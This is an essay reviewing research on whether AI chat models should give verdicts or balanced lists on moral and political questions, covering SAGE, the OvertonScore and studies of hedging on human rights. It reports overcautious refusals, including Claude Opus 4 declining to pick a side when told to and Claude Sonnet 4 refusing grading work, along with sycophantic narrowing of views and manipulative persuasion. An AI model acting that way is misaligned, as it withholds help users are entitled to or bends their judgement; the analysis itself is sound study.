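Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *For Questions of Ought, AI Could Use Some SAGE Advice* that, on normative questions without a known right answer, the main danger is that a model will reduce users' agency by steering them towards its conclusions instead of helping them reach their own. They consider this a greater danger than the model being incorrect.

A patient who takes a doctor's word for the right dose of a drug loses nothing important, but a user who takes a chatbot's word on a moral question might. An employee who reports a colleague's mistake only because a chatbot said to may be doing the right thing, but can't explain to the colleague why it was right. When a smaller mistake comes along next month, the employee will have to ask again. Someone who had worked through the reasons could explain the first decision and make the second without asking.

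None of this means a model should have no influence on what people think. Stray describes how a company could train a model to have none, by measuring users' voting intentions before and after a conversation and adjusting the model until those intentions stopped changing. Such a model would be trained to *prevent* people from changing their minds, so it might hide crucial information or lie to keep a good argument from persuading them. Stray thinks people should change their minds when they meet better facts and arguments.

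That concession makes the case for withholding verdicts harder to state. A verdict that comes with reasons can also persuade through those reasons, so defenders of withholding them have to claim that the verdict itself adds pressure, because users trust the model or would rather not think the question through. Experiments can test this claim.

### SAGE, or asking a simulated public

Milli and colleagues propose a way for a model to help with normative questions without acting as the judge. They call it simulation-augmented generation (SAGE). The model consults simulated people and reports what they think, much as a search tool consults documents. Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, illustrate it with the question "Should we have mandatory national military service?" The model would go through these steps:

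1. It chooses a population suited to the question, such as the people of the user's country. The user may be able to change this choice.
2. It selects a few simulated members of that population. Each is a language model that answers as a particular person would, working from material such as the person's age, politics and past statements.
3. It asks them for their judgement in their own words. Some might bring up the country's readiness for war, and others what young people would give up by serving.
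4. It combines their answers into one reply.
5. It tells the user whom it consulted and how representative the result is.

The second step poses a technical problem, because asking thousands of simulated people would be slow and expensive. Kraiczy and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of about 1,000 and consulting about ten of them on each question. A program that needs little compute estimates where each member would stand, and an algorithm uses the estimates to choose the ten.

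The algorithm is designed to represent groups in proportion to their size. Suppose that, of 1,000 simulated people, 600 support national service for defence, 300 oppose it because of the burden on young people, and 100 want a civilian scheme instead. Each person starts with one vote, and filling each of the ten places uses up 100 votes. The first group can therefore fill six places, the second three and the third one. Real opinions don't divide so neatly, so the algorithm first counts only people whose views are very close to a candidate's, then gradually loosens this requirement until the candidate has enough votes for a place.

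Kraiczy and colleagues tested the method on opinions about the 2024 protests on American campuses, using simulations of 310 people, and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. The method met their standard of proportional representation more often than random selection or a common clustering method did. It met the standard less reliably as the number of places grew, probably because smaller groups then had a claim to a place and prediction errors mattered more.

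These tests show that ten simulated people can stand in for a larger simulated pool, but not that the pool's views match the public's. Kraiczy and colleagues call the difference between a simulation and the person it represents the fidelity gap, which they could not measure in these experiments. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) warns that simulations can misrepresent the people they model. It argues that nobody should simulate a population without its participation, or treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.

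Choosing the population also involves a value judgement. On national service, the population could be all adults or only the young people who would have to serve, and the two groups might well answer differently. SAGE at least shows the user this choice and lets them dispute it, unlike an ordinary chat model.

Vacuous balance could still arise at the fourth step. Kraiczy and colleagues leave the method for combining the answers to future work. A model could take ten thoughtful replies and reduce them to "some people stress defence, while others worry about the burden on young people". The user would then have a representative sample of opinion but still not know what the decision depends on.

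### Overton pluralism and how to score it

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simpler goal: one reply should cover every reasonable answer. It borrows the term "Overton window" from political science, where it means the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

Their definitions separate correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that "significant swaths" of the population agree with. The Overton window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and a reply is Overton-pluralistic if it includes or combines all of them and no others.

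The word "or" in the second definition is a problem because it lets an answer into the window through popularity alone, even if the evidence for it is poor. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a badly drawn window could lead to false balance, and suggest that a model should state how much support or certainty each answer has. They noted in 2024 that models were not good at this. On student debt, such a model would have to state how well the evidence supports the claim that cancellation favours the poor.

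Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the idea into a number called the OvertonScore. For a single question, the calculation is:

coverage = viewpoints that the reply represents ÷ all viewpoints in the window

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over many questions, where coverage is the share of distinct viewpoints a reply represents. When the team asked Americans about gun control, they found six viewpoints. A reply that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%), would have a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. If the same model represented three out of four viewpoints on another question, its coverage there would be 0.75, and its OvertonScore over the two questions would be 0.54. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by how many people hold it. The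 gun control reply would get about 0.66 on this version, because only about a third of participants hold the four viewpoints it leaves out.

To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three questions from a set of 60. Participants wrote their opinion, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well replies from eight models represented their perspective. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. A viewpoint counted as covered if its group gave the reply an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

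The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored 0.39 on average. Representing just one viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, and pooling the best coverage from all eight models scored only 0.69. These models all date from 2025 or earlier and now have successors, but the result shows that a reply can look balanced and still leave out most of the people who disagree.

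Participants judged whether a reply represented *them*, so a thin list could score poorly. The bare list on student debt mentions that cancellation would "treat people who repaid their loans unfairly", which may be too brief for someone who went without holidays for ten years to clear a loan to feel represented. But a long list that described every viewpoint well could get a perfect OvertonScore of 1.0 without weighing any of them, so the score can't detect vacuous balance if the list is full enough.

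Low political slant doesn't guarantee wide coverage either. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results for seven of the models with an earlier study of perceived slant, and the models people had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but the researchers plausibly suggest that a generic, middle-of-the-road reply can seem neutral because it includes so little.

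Developers can train models to cover more perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a very small model (1.5 billion parameters) scored 41.3 on one coverage test after such training, compared with 23.2 when researchers only instructed it to give several perspectives. But *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models presented a narrower range of views after users revealed their own, which is a form of sycophancy.

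Adding more views to a reply doesn't always improve it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a model can appear more pluralistic just by adding views, including ones nobody has good grounds for. Stray and colleagues object that the OvertonScore never falls when a reply gets longer, although readers may find it less useful.

### If true neutrality is impossible

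All of these proposals face the objection that no answer is neutral. Fisher and colleagues accept this objection for several reasons. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Moderation, the midpoint between left and right, is itself a political position. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. And since a model learns from human writing and ratings, it picks up biases from both.

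They reply with the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A judge can't be free of all bias, but we still prefer a judge who hears both parties to one who hears only the plaintiff.

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recount that Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and considered neutrality of effect plainly impossible. Any school, however fair, will make some ways of life more popular than others. A chat model will also affect what people believe, whatever it does. The case for leaving verdicts to users requires only that its developers try not to set out to make one side win, which they can still do.

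Fisher and colleagues then describe eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Four concern a single reply, three one system's overall behavior, and one all AI systems together. The last column of the table, which is not part of their framework, shows how the definition of vacuous balance applies to each.

| Approximation | What it involves | Does it invite vacuous balance? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to respond | No, but the user learns nothing |
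| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Yes, since a general list is an easy way to avoid answering |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Yes, unless it also weighs them or says what they depend on |
| Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels it as slanted | No |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats similar questions alike, whoever asks | Somewhat, because generic wording suits everyone |
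| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | No, but it invites sycophancy |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known biases | No |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among systems with different leanings | No |

Half of these methods allow a model to take a side, as long as users know about its leaning, share it or can use another model. People can therefore reject partisanship without having to support answers that only list considerations on both sides.

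Fisher and colleagues rate both avoidance and reasonable pluralism as useful, meaning that they give users helpful information they can act on. This is too generous to avoidance. In their own example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies that schools serve children aged 5 to 18. They are more critical of pluralism's other drawbacks, noting that replies can become long and make weak views look as credible as strong ones.

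Their tests also suggest that models can present several sides even on questions that don't need it. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and put them to several models, expecting direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time, while GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time. These figures are rough because GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time.

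### What defenders expect of a balanced answer

People who want models to withhold verdicts still want substantive answers. Stray points out that it is easy to write replies that neither side likes, and says that balanced answers must also be good. He proposes a standard called maximum equal approval, under which both sides should approve of a reply equally and as much as possible. Stray and colleagues note that a refusal may show no slant and still fail this standard. They also cite John Stuart Mill, who wanted people to meet opposing views in their most persuasive form.

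Together, the proposals set a high standard for a balanced reply. It should state each position in a way its supporters would accept, include widely held positions as well as the two most familiar ones, and indicate how strong the evidence for each is. A SAGE reply should also identify whose opinions it reports.

What these proposals don't clearly require is that the reply connect the positions to a decision. Stray and colleagues' own "balanced" replies, for instance, consisted of a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, which is close to the bare list. If the purpose is to help users reach their own conclusions, this is a serious omission, because a user can't weigh two considerations without knowing how they bear on each other. An invented reply on national service shows how a model could do better without giving a verdict:

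> It depends on what you want national service to achieve. If you want more soldiers, you could compare it with paying volunteers better. Conscripts cost the treasury less, but the country loses the work or study they would have been doing, so a smaller defence budget doesn't prove that conscription is cheaper. If you want people from different backgrounds to mix, a civilian scheme might do that too, so you'd need evidence that the military part adds something. If you think the state has no right to take a year of anyone's life outside an emergency, neither point will matter much. Supporters who think citizens owe their country a year's service won't care much about the cost either. Which of these is closest to your concern?

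## The case for giving an answer

Suppose a member of a school's governing board must soon vote on whether to ban phones. She has read the arguments on both sides. She tells a chat model what matters most to her and asks how she should vote. A balanced reply explaining what each argument depends on could have helped her earlier, but now the model can help her only by drawing a conclusion.

### What the user asked for

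The philosopher Paul Grice thought that conversation works because speakers follow a Cooperative Principle, under which each remark should serve the accepted purpose of the exchange. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) sums up his more detailed rules as requiring speakers to be informative, speak from knowledge, and be relevant and clear. The governor is asking in order to reach a decision, so a list of arguments she already has is not informative. If she asked a fellow governor how to vote and he read the head teacher's letter back to her, she would think he was avoiding the question.

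An invented reply shows what a verdict could add:

> I would vote to ban phones in lessons but allow them at lunch. A phone in a lesson distracts its owner and also the pupils nearby, who didn't choose to be distracted. At lunch, it mostly harms the pupil using it, so that pupil's freedom should count for more. The best argument against this is that fights in group chats may start at lunch and carry on in class. If your staff see a lot of that, a ban for the whole day makes more sense.

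The governor may disagree with the reply. Reading it may make her realize that she already believed the opposite, that twelve-year-olds have no great claim to freedom at lunchtime. Because the reply weighs the considerations and reaches a conclusion, she can compare its reasoning with her own.

People who want models to withhold verdicts often appeal to the user's autonomy, but a governor who asks a model for its view before she votes has already chosen to hear one more opinion. Withholding the model's conclusion to protect her independence overrides that choice. This argument works only if she will treat the verdict as advice and not copy it. It also doesn't apply to people who never asked for a recommendation. A pupil writing an essay on phone bans wants the arguments, and a verdict might get in the way.

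### Vagueness and honesty

A reply can mislead people even if every sentence in it is true. If you ask a friend whether a restaurant is any good and she tells you the chairs are comfortable, you will conclude that the food is bad. Grice called this kind of unstated message an implicature. Most readers will likewise take a list of three points for a phone ban and three against to mean that the two sides are about equally strong. If the model would choose a ban nearly every time someone pressed it, the list misleads them.

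A company may prefer that its AI give lists of considerations because they attract fewer complaints, and someone reading the reply can't tell whether the question is close or the company is cautious. This is why Anthropic treats deliberate vagueness as a matter of honesty and not just of style.

Honesty doesn't require a model to take a position, though. A model with no consistent leaning conceals nothing by listing considerations, and one that has a leaning can openly decline to share it, as Anthropic allows.

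### Questions with an accepted answer

Some normative questions have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. If a parent asks whether it is all right to leave a toddler in a hot car to save the cost of a babysitter, a reply that weighs convenience against safety is worse than unhelpful, because it implies that reasonable people disagree. Fisher and colleagues found that models sometimes present several sides of questions about human rights when one would be enough.

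Contested questions can also have parts that almost nobody contests. Some pupils with diabetes use a phone to read their glucose sensor, and supporters and opponents of a school phone ban would nearly all agree that those pupils need an exemption. A model can say so firmly whether or not it takes a position on the ban. If it lists "medical needs" as a point against the ban, it makes the problem look like a reason to vote no, when one line in the policy would solve it.

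General agreement does not prove an answer right, since most people in many societies once accepted slavery. A model that relies on agreement should therefore also give the reason behind the accepted answer, so that users can judge that reason.

### False balance in newspapers

Journalists argued about balance long before chat models existed. The best-known study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. It sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles and sorted them by how much attention each gave to the competing views.

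Of the 340 articles that dealt with the causes of warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the claim that humans were contributing to it and the claim that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Climate scientists largely agreed that humans were contributing. Readers of these articles would have thought the scientists were evenly divided, although each article followed the ordinary rules of fair reporting.

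Another 35% of the articles reported both claims but made clear that the human contribution was real. Boykoff and Boykoff judged this group the closest to the science, ahead of the 6% that covered only the human contribution. Articles could therefore avoid false balance by reporting the weaker side and saying that it was weaker. An answer that takes a position and includes the best objection to it does the same.

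According to research on journalism, reporters often quote both sides instead of checking who is right, because they lack the time or expertise to check. A chat model's bare list of considerations can also take the place of checking, but lack of time or expertise is a weaker excuse here, because a model with web search can find and compare the main studies within minutes.

The comparison with climate coverage applies to the factual parts of a dispute. Researchers can study whether pupils' marks improve after a school bans phones, and an AI answer of "some say yes, others say no" that leaves out the research repeats the newspapers' mistake.

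The argument against balance works much less well for values than for science. The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff quote, thought giving both sides equal weight was "a fundamental check on biased reporting" on political and social questions, but he objected to reporters applying the rule to science. Someone who accepts his view has a reason to want balance on most of the questions that chat models avoid.

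In the second half of the study, 78% of 367 articles on what to do about warming gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious, voluntary steps to urgent, compulsory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because scientists and international agreements had called for immediate and mandatory action. The blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they confused what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection is largely right. Scientists can estimate whether voluntary cuts would meet a given target, but their research can't settle how much people alive now should pay to protect people who aren't born yet.

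A profession can drop the habit of false balance. Mooney reported in *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?* that a later study by Max Boykoff found the American press no longer showed it in covering global warming.

The press critic Jay Rosen made a broader complaint that also applies to questions of value. He borrowed the phrase "the view from nowhere" from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to describe political reporters who place themselves between two parties and ask to be trusted for doing so. This position protects reporters from accusations of bias, but it doesn't help readers work out which party has the better case. Rosen preferred reporters to state their own perspective and show the work behind their conclusions. That remedy suits newspapers better than a widely used chat model, because readers can choose among newspapers.

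### A stated position can be challenged

*From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar criticism to language models. It argues that "bias" is the wrong word for much of what these models do, because the word implies that an unbiased version exists. It proposes "positionality" instead, a term from feminist philosophy for the place from which someone sees and speaks.

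Murray-Rust and colleagues contrast this with two other accounts. They say companies present their models as speaking from nowhere. The researcher W. Russell Neuman suggests that models might speak from everywhere, since they contain representations of many social identities without belonging to any. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that this "everywhere" is a particular sample of text, shaped by particular raters and a particular company. They conclude that people can contest a position but not a view from nowhere. The governor, for example, can dispute the claim that a pupil's freedom counts for more at lunchtime, but she would find little to dispute in the claim that there are good arguments on both sides.

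A model's answer is useful only if the model can defend it when questioned. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas chosen for having no clearly preferred answer. Each model gave a verdict in its own words. A second model then identified the type of argument used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for example, one question is how likely those consequences are. The first model answered, and two judge models scored whether its claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. When the judges disagreed about a failure, the researchers decided.

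Most defences held up, but 18% had at least one failure. GPT-5.4 failed in 1% of its defences, Llama 3.3 in 51%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 55%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were also the judges, so they could have favoured their own defences, but both marked Claude's defences as insufficient about equally often.

Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and more open self-doubt. Models seldom contradicted themselves. More often, they softened a claim after it was challenged but didn't give it up. Henselmans and colleagues cite the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, who thought that a speaker who keeps evading commitment makes a discussion pointless. Walton and Krabbe said the same of a speaker who never gives way. A model should soften its verdict if, for example, the governor mentions that pupils at her school use their phones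 to translate lessons, but this test couldn't tell a good concession from a bad one.

A sound defence doesn't make a verdict correct either, because a skilful debater can defend both sides. It also doesn't guarantee that the stated reasons produced the verdict. The researchers compared the reasoning a model wrote before its verdict, or the developer's summary of that reasoning, with the justification it gave afterwards. Depending on the model, the two used the same type of argument in only 58% to 80% of cases. The governor can test the reasons she reads, but she can't assume they explain how the model reached its verdict.

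### What a verdict does to the listener's judgement

Philosophers have long debated whether people should take moral claims on trust. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone wondering whether eating meat is permissible. It seems fine for her to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe the answer, but odd to ask whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt the friend's view. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons *pure moral testimony*.

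Her own explanation is that pure testimony can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can do six things:

1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong
2. explain it in their own words
3. reach the conclusion from the reasons
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case
5. give the reasons when told the conclusion
6. give the right reasons in a similar case

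People develop these abilities through practice. Hills thinks the abilities matter because they help people judge new cases and because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but the action lacks moral worth.

If a model told the governor only "Vote yes", it would be giving her pure moral testimony. The longer reply includes a reason, which is that phones distract pupils who didn't choose to be distracted. If the board discusses smartwatches next month, she can work out for herself whether watches do the same. Hills doesn't object to advice that the listener assesses critically, and thinks a virtuous person will willingly take advice and talk moral problems through.

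A bare list also does badly by this standard. To understand why a ban is right, the governor has to grasp which consideration makes it right. A list of six considerations with no conclusion doesn't identify which one, so it doesn't give her the understanding that defenders of withholding want to protect. She has to develop it alone, which may be good practice if she has time, but works poorly when she has to vote on Thursday.

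Other philosophers object less to moral trust. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that relying on someone's word is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad. Karen Jones describes Peter, a man committed to opposing sexism but poor at recognising it, and argues that he should sometimes believe the women who point it out even when he can't see their reasons. Jones and Schroeter (2014) add that people deciding something together sometimes need to defer to one another a little, and that too much self-trust can derail the discussion.

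*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* criticises Hills's account as too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters to moral understanding. This criticism is a problem for chat models, which have no first-hand experience of teaching. A teacher who has tried to hold the attention of thirty teenagers with phones may understand something about the ban that no written explanation conveys, so the governor would do well to ask one.

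It is also hard to know whom to trust. Hills points out that people only need an adviser who is right about the question at hand, not about every moral question. They can often find one by looking at a person's experience and judgement. The governor knows which of her colleagues has taught for twenty years, but she has no such way to tell whether a chat model is good at questions about schools. This is another argument for a model giving its reasons, since she can assess those without first deciding whether to trust the model.

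Giving reasons for a verdict doesn't help users who read only the first line. They accept the verdict on the model's word alone, however carefully the model explained it.

### Who answers for what a model asserts?

When a person says "you should vote for the ban", they stake some of their credibility on it. If the advice was careless, the person they advised can complain and stop listening to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can make assertions of this kind.

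Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. They think that models trained for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. Almotahari reaches the same conclusion by arguing that assertion depends on a kind of respect for the listener that present models can't have. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, grants that people can judge a model's outputs by moral standards, but holds that responsibility requires an agent with commitments of its own.

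Others put less weight on what goes on inside the speaker. Freiman and Miller, whom Almotahari quotes, ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn their gate number either way. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find good reasons on both sides of the question of whether chatbots can make assertions, and treat it as a dilemma.

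One solution is to hold the company responsible for what its AI tells users, and courts have started to do so. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat a chatbot on a medical practice's website as a third party, in line with a Canadian decision from 2024.

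These rulings give companies a reason to get facts right, but they offer much less to someone who follows bad moral advice. A court can establish whether a clinic's chatbot misled consumers about the clinic more easily than it can decide whether a pupil's freedom at lunchtime should have been given more weight. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* also doubts that an owner can fully stand in for the chatbot, because speakers owe the commitments they make in speech to each other. Google can pay damages, but it can't join the governor's conversation to defend the advice.

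If models can't vouch for their answers, the governor shouldn't treat a verdict as a promise that it is right. She can still check whether the argument for it works, as she would with an unsigned memo. A bare list of considerations has the same problem, because "phones distract nearby pupils" is also a claim that someone should be accountable for.

### Verdicts, opinions and persuasion

"Giving an answer" can mean stating a verdict, stating an opinion as the model's own, or trying to change the user's mind. The arguments for answering support some of these much more strongly than others.

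| What the model does | Invented reply to the governor | Do the arguments support it? |
|---|---|---|
| States a verdict | "A ban in lessons is the better option, because the distraction spreads to pupils who didn't choose it." | Yes, when the user asks for one |
| States an opinion as its own | "I care about children's attention, and I hate seeing it wasted." | Mostly not, though the model shouldn't deny a leaning it has |
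| Tries to persuade | "You said your daughter can't sleep because of her phone. Think of her when you vote." | No |

A verdict is about the phone ban, while an opinion is also about the speaker. Everyday phrases such as "I would vote for it" make the two hard to tell apart, but the governor can use the verdict in the table without believing that the model cares about anything. If the philosophers who doubt that models can have commitments are right, a model's statement "I care about children's attention" could be false even if the argument for a ban is sound.

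Persuasion differs from both because its purpose is to get the governor to vote a particular way. A verdict is useful if it helps her decide, even if she votes against it. A model that is trying to persuade her has a reason to leave out the objection about group chats, bring up her daughter and keep arguing after she disagrees.

The reasons for giving a governor an answer also count against pressuring or misleading her into accepting it. She asked for help with a decision, and pressure doesn't help her make it. Leaving out the best objection misleads her in much the same way as a falsely balanced list. An appeal to her daughter's sleep wouldn't help her with the question of smartwatches, and it is harder for anyone else to inspect because another governor would get a different appeal.

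The danger grows as models become more persuasive. Henselmans and colleagues cite research showing that leading AI systems are now more persuasive in live exchanges than expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive to win.

The line between giving a verdict and trying to persuade isn't perfectly sharp, because reasons persuade too. A model could start trying to persuade users without being instructed to if its training rewarded replies that users ended up agreeing with. But people can check for some of the signs. A model that is only giving a verdict includes the strongest objection, gives the same reasons to people with the same facts and values, and stops when the user has heard enough. Persuasion is different when a user asks for a persuasive speech, because they know what they are getting.

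*Toward Reasonable Parrots* (2025) proposes a middle course between silence and persuasion, in which models argue with users to help them think critically rather than do the thinking for them. The governor might state her own view first and ask the model for the best case against it. That would suit someone who wants to test a decision, but someone who hasn't yet formed a view may need the model to take a position they can argue with.

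### Does this give developers more power?

The most serious objection is that verdicts would give a few companies more influence over what huge numbers of people think. Part of the reply is that the companies already have much of this influence. Even for a model that only gives balanced lists, they have to decide which questions count as contested, which positions to include and how to word them. If a list about banning phones in schools left out the view that phones keep isolated pupils in touch with their friends, few readers would notice.

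Hidden system prompts add to this influence. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing around a question explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political quiz.

Verdicts are easier to monitor than lists of considerations. A journalist could ask ten models whether schools should ban phones, publish the answers and repeat the exercise after every update. Detecting a small change in which arguments the models list first would take far more work.

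But making an influence visible doesn't reduce it. Murray-Rust and colleagues also warn that people give language models more credibility than they have earned, and a clear verdict could make this worse. Silence isn't neutral, but giving an answer may still add to a company's power.

The case for giving a verdict is stronger when the answer depends on local facts. The verdict on phones depended partly on whether staff at the governor's school deal with fights that start in group chats. A governor at another school could ask the same model and get the opposite advice, so the model wouldn't be pushing every school the same way. The case is much weaker for whether abortion should be legal, which depends much less on local facts. A model with a settled verdict on that question would give nearly everyone in a country the same answer, perhaps in the weeks before they all voted.

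## How often models give no verdict, and on which questions

It is hard to establish how often models withhold a verdict, because researchers count different things. Some count replies that mention an opposing view, some count refusals to choose between two options, and others count texts that lean neither way. The same model can therefore look evasive by one measure and opinionated by another.

### Basic rights

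Balance is easiest to recognise as a fault when a question has an accepted answer. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether a group should have the right to own property or to be free from slavery. They asked each question about 205 groups, which were the people of 194 states and 11 stateless peoples, such as Kurds, Catalans and Rohingya. Seven models answered in their own words, each giving about 4,700 replies.

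Two AI graders then checked every reply for hedging and non-affirmation. A reply counted as hedging if it included an opposing view, whether it gave that view equal weight, played it down or only hinted at it. It did not count if it raised the opposing view to refute it, or if it only explained how well a country's laws protect the right. A reply counted as non-affirming if it didn't amount to a yes. The researchers recorded hedging or non-affirmation only when both graders found it.

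The table shows the share of groups for which each model committed the fault at least once. The last column gives this share when the question began with "Given their history".

| Model | Hedged | Did not clearly say yes | Hedged after "Given their history" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6% | 2.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.9% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 5.3% | 14.6% |
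| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.4% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9% | 3.4% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% |

These percentages are the share of groups for which a model hedged at least once, not the share of replies that were hedged. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for about 59 groups, but it answered 23 questions about each of them. Cuba and Singapore had the most hedged replies, with six each. The ten groups with the most hedging account for 41 hedged replies, and each of the other 49 or so had one or two. The total is between 90 and 139, or 2% to 3% of the model's replies.

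Gemini 2.5 Pro also answered yes nearly every time, so most of its hedged replies must have given a verdict, affirming the right and then mentioning that some people disagree. Mistral 7B, by contrast, hedged for fewer groups but gave no clear yes for more than a quarter of them.

How often models hedged depended heavily on the right in question. No model hedged on slavery or torture. Models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and also hedged often on property, protest and displacement. They were least likely to give a clear yes on the right to return to one's country.

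Javed and colleagues treat all of this as failure, because human rights law doesn't rank some rights above others. That is a little strict, since "people from Cuba" could include emigrants who have taken another nationality, and whether they should vote in Cuban elections is a fair question. A person's right not to be tortured, however, doesn't depend on where they live.

The differences between groups are harder to excuse. One model firmly supported a stateless people's right to return to their country, but when asked the same question about people from another nation, it included a section of arguments against, citing national security and illegal immigration. The group had a statistically significant effect on hedging in four of the seven models. Which group the question was about also predicted hedging better than the group's level of conflict or whether it had a state.

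The wording of the question also affected how often models hedged. Every model hedged for more groups when the question mentioned their history, even though a group's history has no bearing on whether its members may be enslaved. Asking whether a group should be *denied* a right reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure to 10.2% but raised GPT-4.1's to 21.8%.

The low figures for Claude don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Fisher and colleagues that Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually presented several viewpoints on human rights, because the two studies used different models, questions and definitions. Javed and colleagues didn't count a reply as hedging just because it covered more than one angle, so a reply could say yes and then describe the legal obstacles at length without being counted as hedging.

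### When a government limits a right

People disagree more about when a government may restrict a right than about whether the right exists. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right, such as freedom of movement during a natural disaster. They translated the scenarios into seven other languages and ran the tests between June and October 2025.

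The models responded on a five-point scale from strongly rejecting the restriction to strongly endorsing it. They either picked a number or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then placed on the scale. The midpoint was neutral, and the points on either side of it were for conditional answers, so a model that accepted a curfew only if it ended within a month would not count as neutral. Few tests of this kind have a place for conditional answers.

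The study doesn't show how often models abstained. Its main results are averages, and an average of 3 could come from a model that was neutral every time or from one that strongly rejected half of the restrictions and strongly endorsed the rest. Neutral answers are also hard to tell apart from conditional ones. When two people graded 100 of the written replies, they gave the same score only 56% of the time, although their scores were within one point of each other 95% of the time.

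The results show that a model's answer can change a lot depending on whether it picks a number or writes a paragraph. Llama 3.3 gave quite different answers in the two formats in every language, while Qwen 2.5 was fairly consistent. Four people also rated 20 of the scenarios. None of the eleven models differed significantly from them when picking a number, but nine did when writing a paragraph, mostly by accepting restrictions more readily.

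Models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights. They were more willing to accept severe restrictions after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. Most were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi.

Instructions could override a model's usual position. Gemma 3 27B normally leaned against the restrictions, averaging 2.27, but came close to 5 when told to defend government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Although Claude Sonnet 4 judged the restrictions itself, it refused more than half the time when Samway and colleagues tried using it to grade other models' replies.

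### Refusing to pick a side

A simple way to test whether a model will take a position is to require one. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) told models to choose A or B on 107 American controversies from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Some prompts added "No neutral responses allowed". Each model received six versions of each question 15 times, for a total of 90 replies per issue.

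Claude Opus 4 still refused to take a position in more than 30% of its replies on 19 of the 107 issues. The rate was 83.3% on gun control, 76.7% on American socialism, 74.4% on reparations for slavery and 68.9% on sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. On abortion it was 37.8%. The other models took no position only 0.2% of the time on average.

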